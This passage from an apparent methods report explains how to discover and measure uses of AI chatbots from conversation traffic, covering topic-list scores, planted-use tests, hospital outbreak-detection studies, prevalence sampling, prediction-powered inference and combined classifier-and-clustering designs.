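Mukku and colleagues score a whole list of topics instead of single clusters. Their three measures use *cosine similarity*, which compares the directions of two embeddings. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The "passages" are short extracts from the feedback, each of which makes one point:

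- exclusivity = 100 × (1 − average similarity between pairs of topics)
- exhaustivity = 100 × share of passages with a similarity of at least 0.65 to some topic
- granularity = 100 × average similarity between each passage and its closest topic

The two-number embeddings from earlier illustrate exclusivity and exhaustivity. Suppose a list has one topic for medicine doses at (0.9, 0.1) and one for limericks at (0.1, 0.9). Their similarity is 0.22, so exclusivity is 78. Adding a nearly identical topic for painkillers, at (0.8, 0.2), lowers it to 48. If someone then asks how to get paid for short videos, the request's embedding might be (0.5, 0.5). The request is about neither medicine nor limericks, but its similarity to each of those topics is 0.78, so exhaustivity counts it as covered. With hundreds of dimensions, unrelated texts are rarely this similar, but exhaustivity could still count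 a new use as covered because it is similar to a broad topic.

The measures also pull against each other. TaxCE limits how many separate ideas it can take from each cluster, and changing the limit had these effects on a set of product reviews:

| Most ideas per cluster | Exclusivity | Exhaustivity | Granularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.3 | 62.1 | 64.5 |
| 5 | 85.7 | 78.3 | 76.1 |
| 10 | 81.2 | 79.8 | 76.5 |

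A company that looked only at exclusivity would choose the first row, where 38% of the passages have no close topic. Even with a limit of five, about 22% have none. Those passages would be a good place to look for things the list has missed.

TaxCE beat six other methods on all three measures, but it revises its list until the scores pass set thresholds, which the other methods did not do. The passages also come from TaxCE's first stage. Ratings by three people are more independent evidence. They rated TaxCE 4.4 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.5 for a simpler combination of clustering and a language model and 2.8 for BERTopic.

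The scores mean little outside such comparisons. Mukku and colleagues chose the 0.65 cut-off to match human judgements on 200 passages from each dataset, and advise recalibrating it for a different embedding model.

### Planting a use on purpose

A *planted-use test* measures how often a system finds a rare use that nobody has listed, which none of these other checks does. The company chooses a use it already knows about, such as crossword hints, and removes those conversations from a sample of 100,000. It then mixes a known number back in, perhaps 30, 100 or 300, and runs the system. An analyst who doesn't know what was planted reads the cluster names and writes down any use that the taxonomy lacks. The company repeats this many times with each number and records how often the analyst finds the planted use. Some runs should contain no planted use, to show how often the analyst reports something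 that isn't there.

The results would help the company interpret a search that finds nothing. If the analyst found the crosswords in 18 of 20 runs with 300 conversations but only 2 of 20 with 30, the company would know that the search would probably have found a similar use making up 0.3% of traffic but could easily have missed one making up 0.03%. Twenty runs is still a small number, so the 95% confidence interval for a detection rate of 18 out of 20 is wide, from about 68% to 99%.

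If the company saved the summaries, the computing for 100 runs would cost about $425 at Clio's 2024 prices, but reading all the cluster names would take about 280 hours. Software could search the names for "crossword" instead, but searching for a known word is easier than noticing an unexpected use, so this test would make the system look better than it is.

The company should also plant several different uses, because some are easier to cluster than others. Requests for crossword hints, for example, are much easier to cluster than requests about earning money online, because they resemble each other and little else.

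### Evidence from hospital surveillance

Researchers have run planted tests on hospital records, which involve the same choice between a fixed list and open-ended discovery. When a patient arrives at an American emergency department, a nurse types a short note such as "cough and nasal congestion". Health departments sort these notes into *syndromes*, such as respiratory or gastrointestinal illness, and look for unusual increases. Neill (2012) explains in *New Directions in Artificial Intelligence for Public Health Surveillance* how this sorting can hide an outbreak. Ten extra respiratory cases might not stand out, even if all ten patients were coughing up blood. If a new infection turned people's noses green, the software might file the cases under "unknown", and it could take many of them before anyone noticed.

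Liu and Neill (2011), in *Detecting previously unseen outbreaks with novel symptom patterns*, compared the two approaches directly. They added simulated outbreaks to real emergency records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. One method used the fixed syndromes. The other learned topics, meaning sets of words that tend to occur together, from the nurses' notes. Both then looked for areas where one category had become unexpectedly common. The table gives the average time to detection, with the methods set to raise one false alarm a month:

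| Kind of outbreak | Fixed syndromes | Topics from free text |
|---|---|---|
| Fits a listed syndrome | 5.0 days | 6.9 to 7.7 days |
| Fits no listed syndrome | 10.9 days | About 5 days |

Neill's figure of "about 5 days" summarizes the two versions that kept learning from recent notes, which detected the green noses in 5.3 and 5.6 days and produced keywords such as "green" and "nose". A third version, which learned its topics only from old records, took 6.4 days and couldn't identify the symptom because none of its topics matched. The fixed list was faster for familiar illnesses, probably because experts had built medical knowledge into it, but it described them less precisely. For one type of bleeding, it could report only "hemorrhagic", while the free-text method produced "rectal" and "bleeding".

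*Semantic Scan* (Maurya, Dyer and colleagues, 2016) reports a larger test with withheld categories. The researchers took about 340,000 visits to ten hospitals in the same county and chose the ten most common diagnosis codes. For each code, they removed all its cases and used them to create ten simulated outbreaks. Their system learned topics from 2003 data, then looked in the latest three days for new topics that the old ones couldn't explain. At one false alarm a month, it detected 92% of the 100 outbreaks, in an average of 4.97 days. Three other free-text methods detected 77% to 81%, in an average of 6.05 to 6.44 days. The study did not include fixed syndromes.

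In a second experiment, Maurya and colleagues took a set of Las Vegas restaurant reviews and withheld those for one type of restaurant at a time. They then put back about 20 of the withheld reviews on the first day, 40 on the second, 60 on the third and so on. The system detected 97% of these events, taking an average of 2.44 days, by which time between 60 and 120 of the withheld reviews had appeared.

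These outbreaks were large. *Spatial Semantic Scan* (Maurya, 2015) used similar hospital outbreaks, with three cases on the first day, six on the second and 15 on the fifth. Allegheny County's records contain about 310 visits a day, so the outbreak would make up nearly 5% of visits by day five. A new use of a chatbot might have a tenth of that share, or far less.

Nobles and colleagues ran a later version of the system on real records of more than 28 million emergency visits to 53 New York City hospitals, and compared it with a method that looks for unusual single words. Staff at the city's health department rated the top 500 clusters from each method without knowing which method produced them. They judged 320 of the new system's clusters meaningful, compared with 246 of the keyword method's. This comparison didn't include the fixed syndromes either. Staff rated only clusters that the methods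 reported, so the comparison measured false alarms but couldn't show how many events both methods missed.

Of the new system's top 200 clusters, 102 were real groups of patients that department staff had no reason to investigate, including 28 clusters of car crashes. In a later nine-month experiment, staff marked which kinds of clusters to watch and which to ignore. The system then found 49 highly relevant clusters, compared with 32 for a version that received no feedback.

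For one event, discovered clusters could be compared with what people had already found. After Hurricane Sandy closed clinics in 2012, patients went to emergency departments for dialysis and methadone. City staff noticed this by reading the records and created a new syndrome called "needs medication". When Nobles and colleagues later ran their system on the same records, it found the same needs without those needs being specified in advance.

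As in Liu and Neill's results, a fixed list is probably better at detecting AI uses it already contains, while open-ended discovery is probably better at finding the rest. Their detection times don't carry over to AI traffic, because these systems depend on an outbreak concentrating similar cases in a few neighbourhoods within days. Coordinated spam from a group of new accounts is concentrated in a similar way, but a new hobby spreading slowly across forty countries is not. A company could replace neighbourhoods with countries, products or groups of accounts, and Maurya suggests something similar for people who follow each other on social media.

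The hospital systems also compare recent cases with those from the previous month or so, and set aside topics that were already common. They would therefore have trouble finding a use that had been overlooked from the start. If people had been asking about online earning at a steady rate for years, the systems would never flag it.

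## From a cluster to a reliable rate

A company that finds a cluster of conversations about earning money online still doesn't know how common that use is. Suppose Clio puts 0.6% of a sample in a cluster called "Earn money from videos and online tasks". Some of those conversations will be about something else, such as tax on freelance income. Clio will also have put some conversations with people who want to earn money online in other clusters, perhaps with cover letters and personal profiles. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, so the woman in Multan who asks about cooking videos and then about payments from abroad can count towards only one of those uses.

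The share also depends on the clustering settings. In the four-country study *How People Use ChatGPT*, researchers divided each country's conversations into 500 small clusters, then merged these into roughly 50 after looking at a tree diagram for natural places to stop. To compare countries, they grouped the merged clusters into ten themes by searching the cluster names for keywords. Health makes up 9.2% of Brazilian conversations as a cluster and 17.3% as a theme. In India, the online-earning cluster has 5.7% of conversations, while the theme "Finance/Earning" has 17.7%. These figures aren't mistakes, but none of them is the share of conversations that meet a written definition of health or online earning.

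### Sampling inside and outside the cluster

To turn the cluster into a rate, an analyst first writes a definition that someone who has never seen the cluster could apply, such as "the user wants to make money personally from work or content delivered over the internet". The definition also needs rules for borderline cases. For example, a salaried employee's remote job might not count, while a conversation might count even if the subject comes up only in the last message. The analyst then judges each conversation by the definition and uses the cluster only to find likely examples.

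Next, the analyst draws one random sample from inside the cluster and another from the rest of the traffic. Reviewers label both, ideally shuffled together so that they can't tell where a conversation came from. (The company has to let somebody read the conversations, which rules out Clio's research runs.) The analyst then weights each result by the share of traffic it represents:

prevalence = (share of traffic inside × true share inside) + (share of traffic outside × true share outside)

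Suppose reviewers accept 140 of 200 conversations from inside the cluster and 2 of 1,000 from outside. The standard error in the last column is the typical size of the sampling error:

| Part of traffic | Share of traffic | Accepted by reviewers | Contribution to the rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the cluster | 0.6% | 140 of 200 | 0.42% | 0.02 points |
| Outside the cluster | 99.4% | 2 of 1,000 | 0.20% | 0.14 points |

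The estimated rate is 0.62% of traffic. It is close to the cluster's own share only because two errors nearly cancelled out. The cluster included about 0.18% of traffic that did not belong to the use and missed about 0.20% that did, which is about a third of the use.

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the outside sample, because each of its conversations represents so much traffic. Finding one more member among the 1,000 outside conversations would raise the estimate by 0.1 percentage points, to 0.72%, compared with only 0.003 points for one more among the 200 inside. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 1.1%, and reading more of the cluster would hardly narrow it. Reading 10,000 outside conversations and finding 20 members would narrow it to roughly 0.5% to 0.7%. Sampling the cluster separately still saves work, since a plain random sample would need about 3,100 labels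 to match the precision of these 1,200.

The outside sample is needed even though it consists almost entirely of irrelevant conversations, because without it the count would leave out the members that the clustering missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which an automated checker found no defects in a batch of an AI agent's work and human reviewers confirmed 23. The usual correction for a classifier's errors couldn't recover those defects, because the checker had flagged nothing to adjust.

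Reviewers' mistakes also matter far more outside the cluster. If they wrongly accept one irrelevant conversation in 1,000, they add 0.1 percentage points to the rate, so a second reviewer should check every outside conversation the first accepts. Pinterest takes a similar precaution with its daily estimates of how often users see content that breaks its policies. When an estimate changes unexpectedly, experts review the items that influenced it most before the company accepts the change as real.

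*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest samples content. The company gives every item its own odds of selection, rather than dividing content into items inside and outside a cluster. The odds rise with the item's number of views and with a risk score from a safety model, and a small constant ensures that even items with a score near zero can be selected. To correct for the unequal odds, an item with ten times the odds of another counts a tenth as much for each view. The resulting samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violating items as samples drawn by views alone. When the researchers made the risk score less accurate in a simulation, the estimates stayed correct on average, but the confidence intervals widened by up to 63%.

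A company could do the same with clusters by giving a conversation a higher chance of selection the closer it lies to the cluster's centre. The chance shouldn't rise too steeply, because a few violating items would then be very unlikely to be selected, and any that were selected would carry a very large weight. In Pinterest's simulation, using the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself.

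All these intervals assume that the conversations are independent, but the two outside members might have come from the same person. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella allow for this when they compare groups of users. They redraw their users at random 5,000 times, keeping each person's conversations together, and take the interval from the spread of the results.

### Combining human and machine labels

Reading 10,000 conversations takes people weeks, whereas a classifier that follows the same written definition can label a million. *Prediction-powered inference*, the basic form of PPI++, combines the two kinds of label. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this formula for a proportion:

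rate = *F* − (*f* − *h*)

Here *F* is the share of all traffic that the classifier flags. In the human-labelled sample, *f* is the share that the classifier flags and *h* is the share that the reviewers accept. The 95% confidence interval is:

rate ± 1.96 × √(*D*/*n* + *V*/*N*)

The reviewers label *n* conversations and the classifier labels *N* others. *V* is the variance of the classifier's labels, and *D* is the variance of the difference between its labels and the reviewers'. When *N* is a million, the second term is negligible and the width depends almost entirely on how often the classifier and the reviewers disagree.

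Suppose the classifier flags 0.86% of a million conversations. In a random sample of 5,000, it flags 45 (0.90%) and reviewers accept 31 (0.62%), including 25 that the classifier flagged. The rate is 0.86 − (0.90 − 0.62), or 0.58%:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.62% | 0.40% to 0.84% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.58% | 0.38% to 0.78% |
| The same, with the best weight on the machine labels | 0.60% | 0.44% to 0.76% |

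A million machine labels barely narrow the interval in the second row because the classifier disagreed with the reviewers almost as often as they found a member. It raised 20 false alarms and missed six members, for 26 disagreements in total. For a rare use, the basic formula helps only if there are fewer disagreements than members. With 40 disagreements, the reviewers' labels alone would have given the company a narrower interval.

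*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by adding a weight, *λ*, that controls how much the machine labels count:

rate = *h* + *λ* × (*F* − *f*)

A weight of 1 gives the basic formula, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) explains that the estimate is correct on average for any fixed weight, even if the classifier is biased, and that a well-chosen weight makes it at least as precise as the human labels alone. In this example, the best weight is about 0.55. It gives the estimate in the third row of the table, which is as precise as an estimate from about 9,000 human labels without a classifier.

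Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for yes-or-no labels, the best-weighted version is equivalent in large samples to a simpler calculation. The analyst multiplies the flagged share of traffic by the share of flagged conversations that reviewers accept, does the same for unflagged conversations, and adds the results. Here that gives 0.86% × 25/45 + 99.14% × 6/4,955, which is again 0.60%. This is the inside-and-outside formula with "flagged" in place of "in the cluster", so a cluster can be treated as a rough classifier.

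The two designs differ in which conversations reviewers label. A random sample of 5,000 conversations contains only 45 flagged ones. If reviewers instead labelled 200 flagged conversations and 4,800 others, the standard error of the estimated rate would fall from about 0.08 percentage points to 0.06.

Chen and colleagues also compared these methods with the correction based on a classifier's sensitivity and specificity. When the classifier was right only 60% of the time, that correction gave intervals about ten times as wide as those from the best-weighted method. The simulations covered prevalences of 10% and above and used no more than about 200 human labels. For a use that makes up 0.6% of traffic, 200 labels would include about one member, so the simulations provide little evidence of how well any of the methods would work with so few cases. The savings that Angelopoulos and colleagues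 report also come from more common categories. For example, to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 human labels with a classifier's help and 449 without it.

The human labels can change a machine's rate a great deal. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, the share of police logs in the "Uncertain" category fell from 17.3% to 5.7% after the researchers adjusted for errors that human reviewers had found. The intervals for the less common vulnerabilities stayed wide, partly because the reviewers checked only a limited sample.

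Prediction-powered inference requires a random human-labelled sample from the traffic under study and a classifier that hasn't learned from those labels. Setting some labels aside for training leaves fewer for the estimate. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, instead train the classifier several times, each time leaving out a different part of the labels and using that part to correct its errors. This gave more precise results than setting labels aside. To decide how many human labels to pay for, a company can use the formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which give the same answer as an ordinary sample-size calculation if the classifier's labels are useless.

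### Testing a category on new conversations

A category usually looks better on the conversations that suggested it than on new ones, partly because of chance. Suppose Clio drops clusters with fewer than 100 conversations, and a use would average 90 in a sample of this size. Even with perfect clustering, the use would reach the minimum in only about one sample in six, and those samples would contain about 105 conversations of that use on average. An analyst who discovers the use in one of them would overestimate its share by about a sixth on average. An estimate from a fresh sample would not have this bias.

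The definition is also likely to fit the old conversations too well, because the analyst wrote it with them in mind. For example, Daepp and Slaughter agreed with each other much less on new conversations than on those they had used to develop their classifier.

Searching many categories for patterns adds to the problem. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared men with women and younger users with older ones across dozens of topics and purposes. The confidence interval excluded zero in 21 comparisons, but only four differences remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

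Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, kept discovery separate from part of their testing. They studied 299 American adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety who used Ash, a mental-health chatbot. In the 2026 revision, they asked which therapeutic techniques Ash used and whether these were linked to changes in symptoms. To build the categories, they chose 50 participants at random, subject to a check for balance, and withheld them from the outcome analyses.

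A language model extracted 37,453 short descriptions of techniques from the 50 participants' 606 conversations. Software sorted these into 70 clusters, and a model drafted categories from batches that drew on all the clusters. The final list had ten clinical techniques, such as helping people plan activities, plus a non-clinical category and "none of the above". If the same participants had shaped the categories and supplied the outcomes, a quirk of a few of them could have produced both a category and an apparent link with recovery. Withholding all of a participant's conversations is safer than withholding single conversations, because one person's conversations tend to be alike.

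The separation was incomplete. A table relating Ash's techniques to how ill people were at the start covers 284 of the 286 participants with usable transcripts, so it must include at least 48 of the 50. The researchers made sure that no classifier scored a participant whose conversations it had learned from, but those conversations had still helped to define the categories.

Hull and colleagues also used separate data to check their rates. They divided 4,549 labelled segments of conversation into three parts. The first served to calibrate the classifiers' scores, the second to estimate error rates and the third to test the result. These are three of the techniques in the third part:

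| Technique | Average raw score | After calibration | Share in the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding and emotion regulation | 27.8% | 8.3% | 8.5% |
| Mobilising support from other people | 34.9% | 14.8% | 15.8% |
| Imagery, metaphor and similar exercises | 37.4% | 25.0% | 15.6% |

Calibration worked well for grounding and support but left the rate for imagery and metaphor more than nine points too high. The calibration method makes the average score match the labels in the data used to fit it, so this error could appear only in other data. Three clinical psychologists also judged 55 excerpts, and a majority agreed with the classifiers on 52. That is encouraging overall, but five excerpts per category are too few to reveal a problem with any one category.

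### Estimating what remains unseen

Even a well-measured list can leave out uses that no one has come across. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives their approximate combined share of traffic:

unseen share ≈ number of uses seen exactly once / number of conversations

If reviewers sort 2,000 random conversations by use and 14 of the uses come up exactly once, then about 0.7% of the traffic (14/2,000) belongs to uses they haven't seen. This is because 14 of the conversations have a use that doesn't appear among the other 1,999, so each of them would have revealed a new use had it come last.

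The estimate gives the combined share of the unseen uses, but not what they are or how many there are. It also depends on how finely the reviewers divide uses. In the Ash study, 98% of the 37,453 descriptions occurred only once, so someone who treated each wording as a separate technique would conclude that nearly everything was still unseen. But the model's draft list stayed at 13 categories through 15 rounds of revision.

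A related rule puts an upper limit on the share of any single unseen use. A use with share *p* of traffic has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of not appearing in *n* independent conversations. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so if a use never appears in *n* conversations, its share is below roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence. In the sample of 2,000, that limit is 0.15%. The unseen 0.7% is probably made up of many small uses, since a single use that large would almost certainly have appeared.

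The same rule applies to a safety check in the Ash study. Automatic safeguards flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions as possible crises, and clinicians confirmed that Ash had handled all 76 correctly. They found no missed crisis in a random sample of 1,200 sessions, which puts the rate of missed crises below about 0.25%. At that rate, there could be about 18 missed crises among the sessions that the safeguards didn't flag. If so, the safeguards would have caught only four in five crises. The true limit is somewhat higher, because many of the sessions came from the same people.

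The rule can also test whether a taxonomy is complete. The *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* has 57 types of request, grouped into 14 strategies and six broad modes such as "Information Seeking". Its authors built it mainly from 899 public conversations with chatbots, then tested it on 1,247 user messages from 294 new conversations. They could classify every message and needed no new mode or strategy.

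If the 1,247 messages were independent, the share that needs a new mode or strategy would be below 3/1,247, or about 0.24%. However, the researchers sampled conversations, not messages, and a person editing a story will probably make the same kind of request several times. Treating the 294 conversations as the independent units gives an upper bound of 3/294, or about 1% of conversations. This bound is safer, and it allows for a good deal of unlisted use.

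The limit covers only the modes and strategies, not the 57 types of request, where a new use would probably show up first. The test conversations also came from the same two public collections as the original ones and dated from 2023 and 2024, so they can't show what people have started doing since.

The rule also assumes that the reviewer would recognise a new category. One researcher labelled all the test conversations, having already coded more than half of the 899 used to build the taxonomy, and may have been inclined to fit messages into familiar categories. The taxonomy also has a place for messages that nobody can interpret, where a new kind of request could go unnoticed. If the researcher would have noticed only half of the conversations that needed a new mode or strategy, the limit would double to about 2%.

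## Designs that combine the two

A company can cluster a sample of traffic, define a category for a use it finds there, and measure how often that use occurs. But people will keep inventing new uses, so the company has to keep running both a discovery method and a classifier on the same traffic to find and count them. Published designs differ mainly in which method runs first, and the order affects which uses they miss.

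### Filtering before clustering

A company often knows which part of its traffic it is worried about, but not what it will find there. In the months before the November 2024 US elections, Anthropic looked for unforeseen misuse related to the vote. Tamkin and colleagues describe how Claude first labeled each conversation "Yes" or "No" for whether it related to US politics, voting, democratic participation or the election "at all (even if only loosely)". Clio then clustered the "Yes" conversations. Safety staff reviewed the clusters, and when one looked suspicious, they often ran Clio again or read a limited number of conversations.

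The filter makes a rare use easier to see. Suppose 1% of a million conversations are about politics, and 100 of those 10,000 are requests for fake letters to newspapers. An unfiltered sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about one such request. The filtered set contains all 100, which may be enough to form their own cluster. Clustering the whole million would include them too, but at 100 conversations per cluster the analyst would read 10,000 cluster names instead of 100. At ten seconds each, that takes about 28 hours instead of 17 minutes. The computing cost falls by less, from about $490 for clustering everything to about $300 for filtering the million and clustering the political conversations, at Clio's 2024 prices.

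The filter also limits what the company can discover, because a conversation that gets a "No" never reaches the clustering step. Suppose a campaign asks for chatty posts by made-up residents about a broken bridge, planning to use the posts against the mayor. The requests mention no politician and no vote, so Claude may answer "No" to nearly all of them, even if the filter catches 95% of ordinary political conversations. Asking Claude to include conversations with even a loose connection to politics helps, since a few irrelevant ones do little harm to the clustering. The company can also cluster a sample of the rejected conversations and look for groups that should have passed.

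In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer desktop. It then used a different kind of filter, selecting conversations in which Claude had operated a computer, whatever the purpose. This kind of filter leaves every subject and task open to discovery, whereas the election filter excludes any use that doesn't look political. It is also easier to tell whether a conversation qualifies, because a company's logs normally record when a model has used a tool.

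Both runs led Anthropic to act against accounts, but Tamkin and colleagues don't say how many. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as producing campaign material, which its rules already banned. The paper gives no example from either run of a harm nobody had foreseen, so it is better evidence that this design finds known misuse in a large volume of traffic than that it finds new kinds of misuse.

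### Drafting a list from the traffic

A company that wants to know how often each use occurs needs a list of categories, and a language model can draft one from the conversations. *TnT-LLM* (Wan, Safavi and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft system that does this, tested on Bing Copilot. The researchers began with 1,000 conversations from each of ten weeks in 2023. A language model summarised each conversation in about 20 words, then drafted a list of categories from the first 200 summaries. For each further batch of 200, it checked how well the list fitted, noted problems and revised the list. The researchers ran the process ten times, kept the list that did best on a separate set of conversations, and edited it lightly.

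GPT-4 then used the list to label a larger sample of about 48,000 conversations. Most of these labels were used to train a much cheaper classifier that works on embeddings and can label all of a company's traffic. Microsoft has used the same method of drafting and applying labels to study how people use Copilot in Bing, according to its *Semantic Telemetry*.

GPT-4 could answer "Other" but did so for fewer than 0.5% of conversations, so the lists seemed to leave almost nothing out. However, one of the ten categories of intent, "General Solution and Advice Seeking", is broad enough to cover both a question about earning money from short videos and one about a birthday present.

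A small use was unlikely to get its own category. The researchers asked for ten categories of intent and 25 of subject, drafted from about 5,750 conversations. A use with 0.6% of traffic would appear about 35 times, or once or twice in each batch of 200, while the average subject category would cover 4% of traffic. Wan and colleagues suggest running the process again inside a category to divide it further. If job and career advice made up 5% of traffic and included all the questions about online earning, those questions would then make up about 24 of every 200 summaries.

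Misuse could not appear on the list because the researchers removed all conversations with harmful or inappropriate content before drafting it. Their filtering, which cut the sample by about 4%, protected the people who would read the data, but a safety team using the same procedure would get a list without the categories it most needs.

Human raters mostly preferred TnT-LLM's categories to ones made by clustering embeddings with k-means. The clusters often captured the subject of a conversation well but not what the user wanted. This result may not apply to Clio, because Wan and colleagues embedded the conversations directly, while Clio embeds a short answer about the user's request.

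The cheap classifier was about as accurate as GPT-4, the model that trained it. On 400 English conversations, it agreed with the human consensus on the main intent 65.8% of the time, compared with 65.5% for GPT-4, and on the main subject 64.0% of the time, compared with 63.8%. It did somewhat worse on small categories. On macro F1, a measure of accuracy that weights all categories equally, it scored 0.57 for subjects, compared with 0.60 for GPT-4. Both models disagreed with the human consensus on about a third of the conversations, so a company would still have to correct the resulting rates.

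Allowing several labels per conversation caused a larger problem. GPT-4 assigned 75% of the subject labels that the human reviewers had chosen, but only 44% of its own labels matched theirs. It must have assigned about 1.7 times as many labels as they did (75/44), which would inflate the rates of overlapping tags.

### A list learned from another product

In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) used TnT-LLM to study Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant that can draw on a company's emails, files and meetings. They drafted a list of categories by running TnT-LLM on WildChat's public ChatGPT conversations rather than on Copilot Chat's own traffic, then merged it with categories that Microsoft's product managers had chosen. They also refined the classifier's instructions on examples from WildChat. GPT-4.1-mini then labelled 175,274 prompts from one week in February 2026,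 one picked at random from each conversation, with three others as context.

Microsoft's privacy rules kept people from reading the business customers' conversations, which may be why the researchers turned to public ones from WildChat. But WildChat contains few if any uses that depend on a company's own files and meetings, so such a use could be on the list only if a product manager had thought of it. The list does include questions about the user's own company, a category the product managers probably supplied. These questions make up about a third of all information seeking in Copilot Chat.

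A use that appeared in neither source had no category. About 8% of prompts were labelled "ambiguous/other", slightly more than summarising, planning and meetings combined. Clustering those prompts would be a good way to look for uses missing from the merged list, and Microsoft could do it without anyone reading them.

Once the list was fixed, the researchers could use it to measure change over time. Between June and September 2025, information seeking fell from 38% to 33% of prompts, while editing and polishing text rose from under 22% to 28.5%. The list was less useful for comparisons with other companies' products. To compare Copilot Chat with ChatGPT, the researchers matched their categories to OpenAI's topics by hand. They counted Excel data analysis as "Technical Help", which made up 14% of Copilot use and 10% of work-related ChatGPT use. Data analysis accounts for 1.5% of prompts, so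 this choice could explain up to about 1.5 points of the gap.

Counts and colleagues also labelled 105,000 conversations with O*NET work activities. To guard against false detections, they dropped any activity with less than 0.05% of the total, about 35 conversations on the users' side. They treat the missing activities, including 140 of the 238 in banking, as areas where AI use could grow. People may already use AI for some of these activities, but too rarely to pass the cut-off.

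### Comparing a classifier with a second measure

A company can look for its classifier's mistakes by measuring the same traffic in another way. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude give 500,000 random conversations from two weeks in autumn 2024 a *concern score* from 1 (completely benign) to 5 (such as an explicit threat of violence). They compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The correlation across clusters was 0.71, so each measure accounts for only about half of the variation in the other.

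The clusters where the measures disagree are the useful ones:

| | Classifiers flag few | Classifiers flag many |
|---|---|---|
| High concern score | Possible misses, such as translations of sexually explicit text | Agreement, such as role-play with no ethical limits |
| Low concern score | Agreement, such as legal discussions | Possible false alarms, such as choosing a profile picture |

A cluster can also suggest the reason for an error. The classifiers may have wrongly flagged résumés because they are full of personal details and Anthropic's rules ban tracking or targeting people. One cluster of possible misses contained requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence. The classifiers had flagged only 60% of its conversations, but Claude may have refused some of the rest, so a missed flag doesn't always mean that a user got harmful text.

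This method assumes the concern score is correct, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. To check the score, people rated 200 conversations on the same scale, and their ranking correlated with Claude's at 0.84. But safety tools had flagged half of those conversations, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. If exactly half had been harmful, a model that could only tell harmful from harmless, and was right 92% of the time, would also have reached a correlation of 0.84. In traffic where 1% of conversations are harmful, nine out of ten conversations that model labeled harmful would be harmless. A rank correlation also ignores the level of the scores, so a model that rated every conversation one point higher than people did would still correlate perfectly.

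The score and the classifiers measure slightly different things. Claude is instructed to give a 4 to conversations involving potential self-harm, but a person who confides such thoughts to a chatbot may not have broken any rule. A cluster of these conversations could look like conversations the classifiers missed, even if the classifiers were right not to flag them.

Averages can hide a small problem inside an otherwise harmless cluster. If five of 100 conversations score 5 and the others score 1, the average is 1.2. The paper's chart leaves out clusters with an average below 1.75, so this cluster would appear only if at least 19 of the 100 conversations scored 5. Before changing a classifier, a company should therefore have people read conversations from the clusters where the measures disagree, and some from clusters that both measures rate as harmless.

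### Asking the labeller to report gaps

A model can also identify unlisted uses while it labels traffic. It chooses a category for each request and records whether that category's definition covers the request. If not, it adds a few words describing what the user wants, and the company clusters these descriptions.

In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a similar prompt to list the ways chatbots fail during long conversations. They started with failure types from earlier research. They then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro whether the list covered each case in samples from two collections of test conversations. If it didn't, the model had to propose a new type. The researchers reviewed every proposal and merged or dropped those that overlapped. The final list has seven types, including contradicting an earlier answer and refusing a question the chatbot could have answered.

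Tang and colleagues left out "factual error" because their narrower types already covered the cases they cared about. Very broad categories also make gaps harder to find, because a model can correctly place almost anything in them. If the list includes "how-to advice", a question about how to earn money from cooking videos already fits, so the model has no gap to report. Gap reports are therefore most useful when the definitions are narrow and state what they exclude.

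Designs that have a model report gaps in fixed categories can work even if it misses most gaps. In a million conversations, a use that accounts for 0.6% of traffic would appear 6,000 times. If the model reports a gap in only 5% of those conversations, the company gets 300 similar descriptions, which could well form a cluster. The model might also wrongly report a gap in 1% of the remaining conversations, adding 9,940 descriptions, but these would concern many different things.

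Conversely, a model prompted for new categories may propose too many. For example, it might split online earning into several categories that someone would then have to merge.

### Learning from known categories to find new ones

*Generalized category discovery* is a more formal approach to the same problem. It starts with examples that people have labelled with known categories and a larger unlabelled collection containing examples from both known and new categories. It aims to assign each unlabelled example to its known category or group it with others of the same new kind. Sagar Vaze and colleagues introduced the term in 2022 for images, and other researchers have applied the idea to text.

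In outline, Vaze and colleagues' method has three steps:

1. Training adjusts the embeddings so that examples with the same label lie closer together. It also makes the embeddings of two slightly altered versions of any example similar, whether or not the example has a label.
2. The software clusters everything several times with different numbers of centres, ignoring the labels, and keeps the number that best reproduces the known categories.
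3. It then runs a version of k-means in which labelled examples must stay in their own category, while the others go to the nearest centre. A centre with no labelled examples may represent a new category.

Training on the labels reduces the effect of differences within a category. Ordinary k-means may split the how-to requests in half before it separates the smaller group about online earning. If reviewers have labelled both halves "how-to advice", training moves them closer together. Splitting them then lowers the total squared distance by less, and the small group is more likely to get its own centre.

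Old labels can also hide a new use. If reviewers had no category for earning money online and labelled those requests "how-to advice", training on those labels will draw similar requests towards "how-to advice". The company should therefore remove doubtful examples from its gold labels before using this method.

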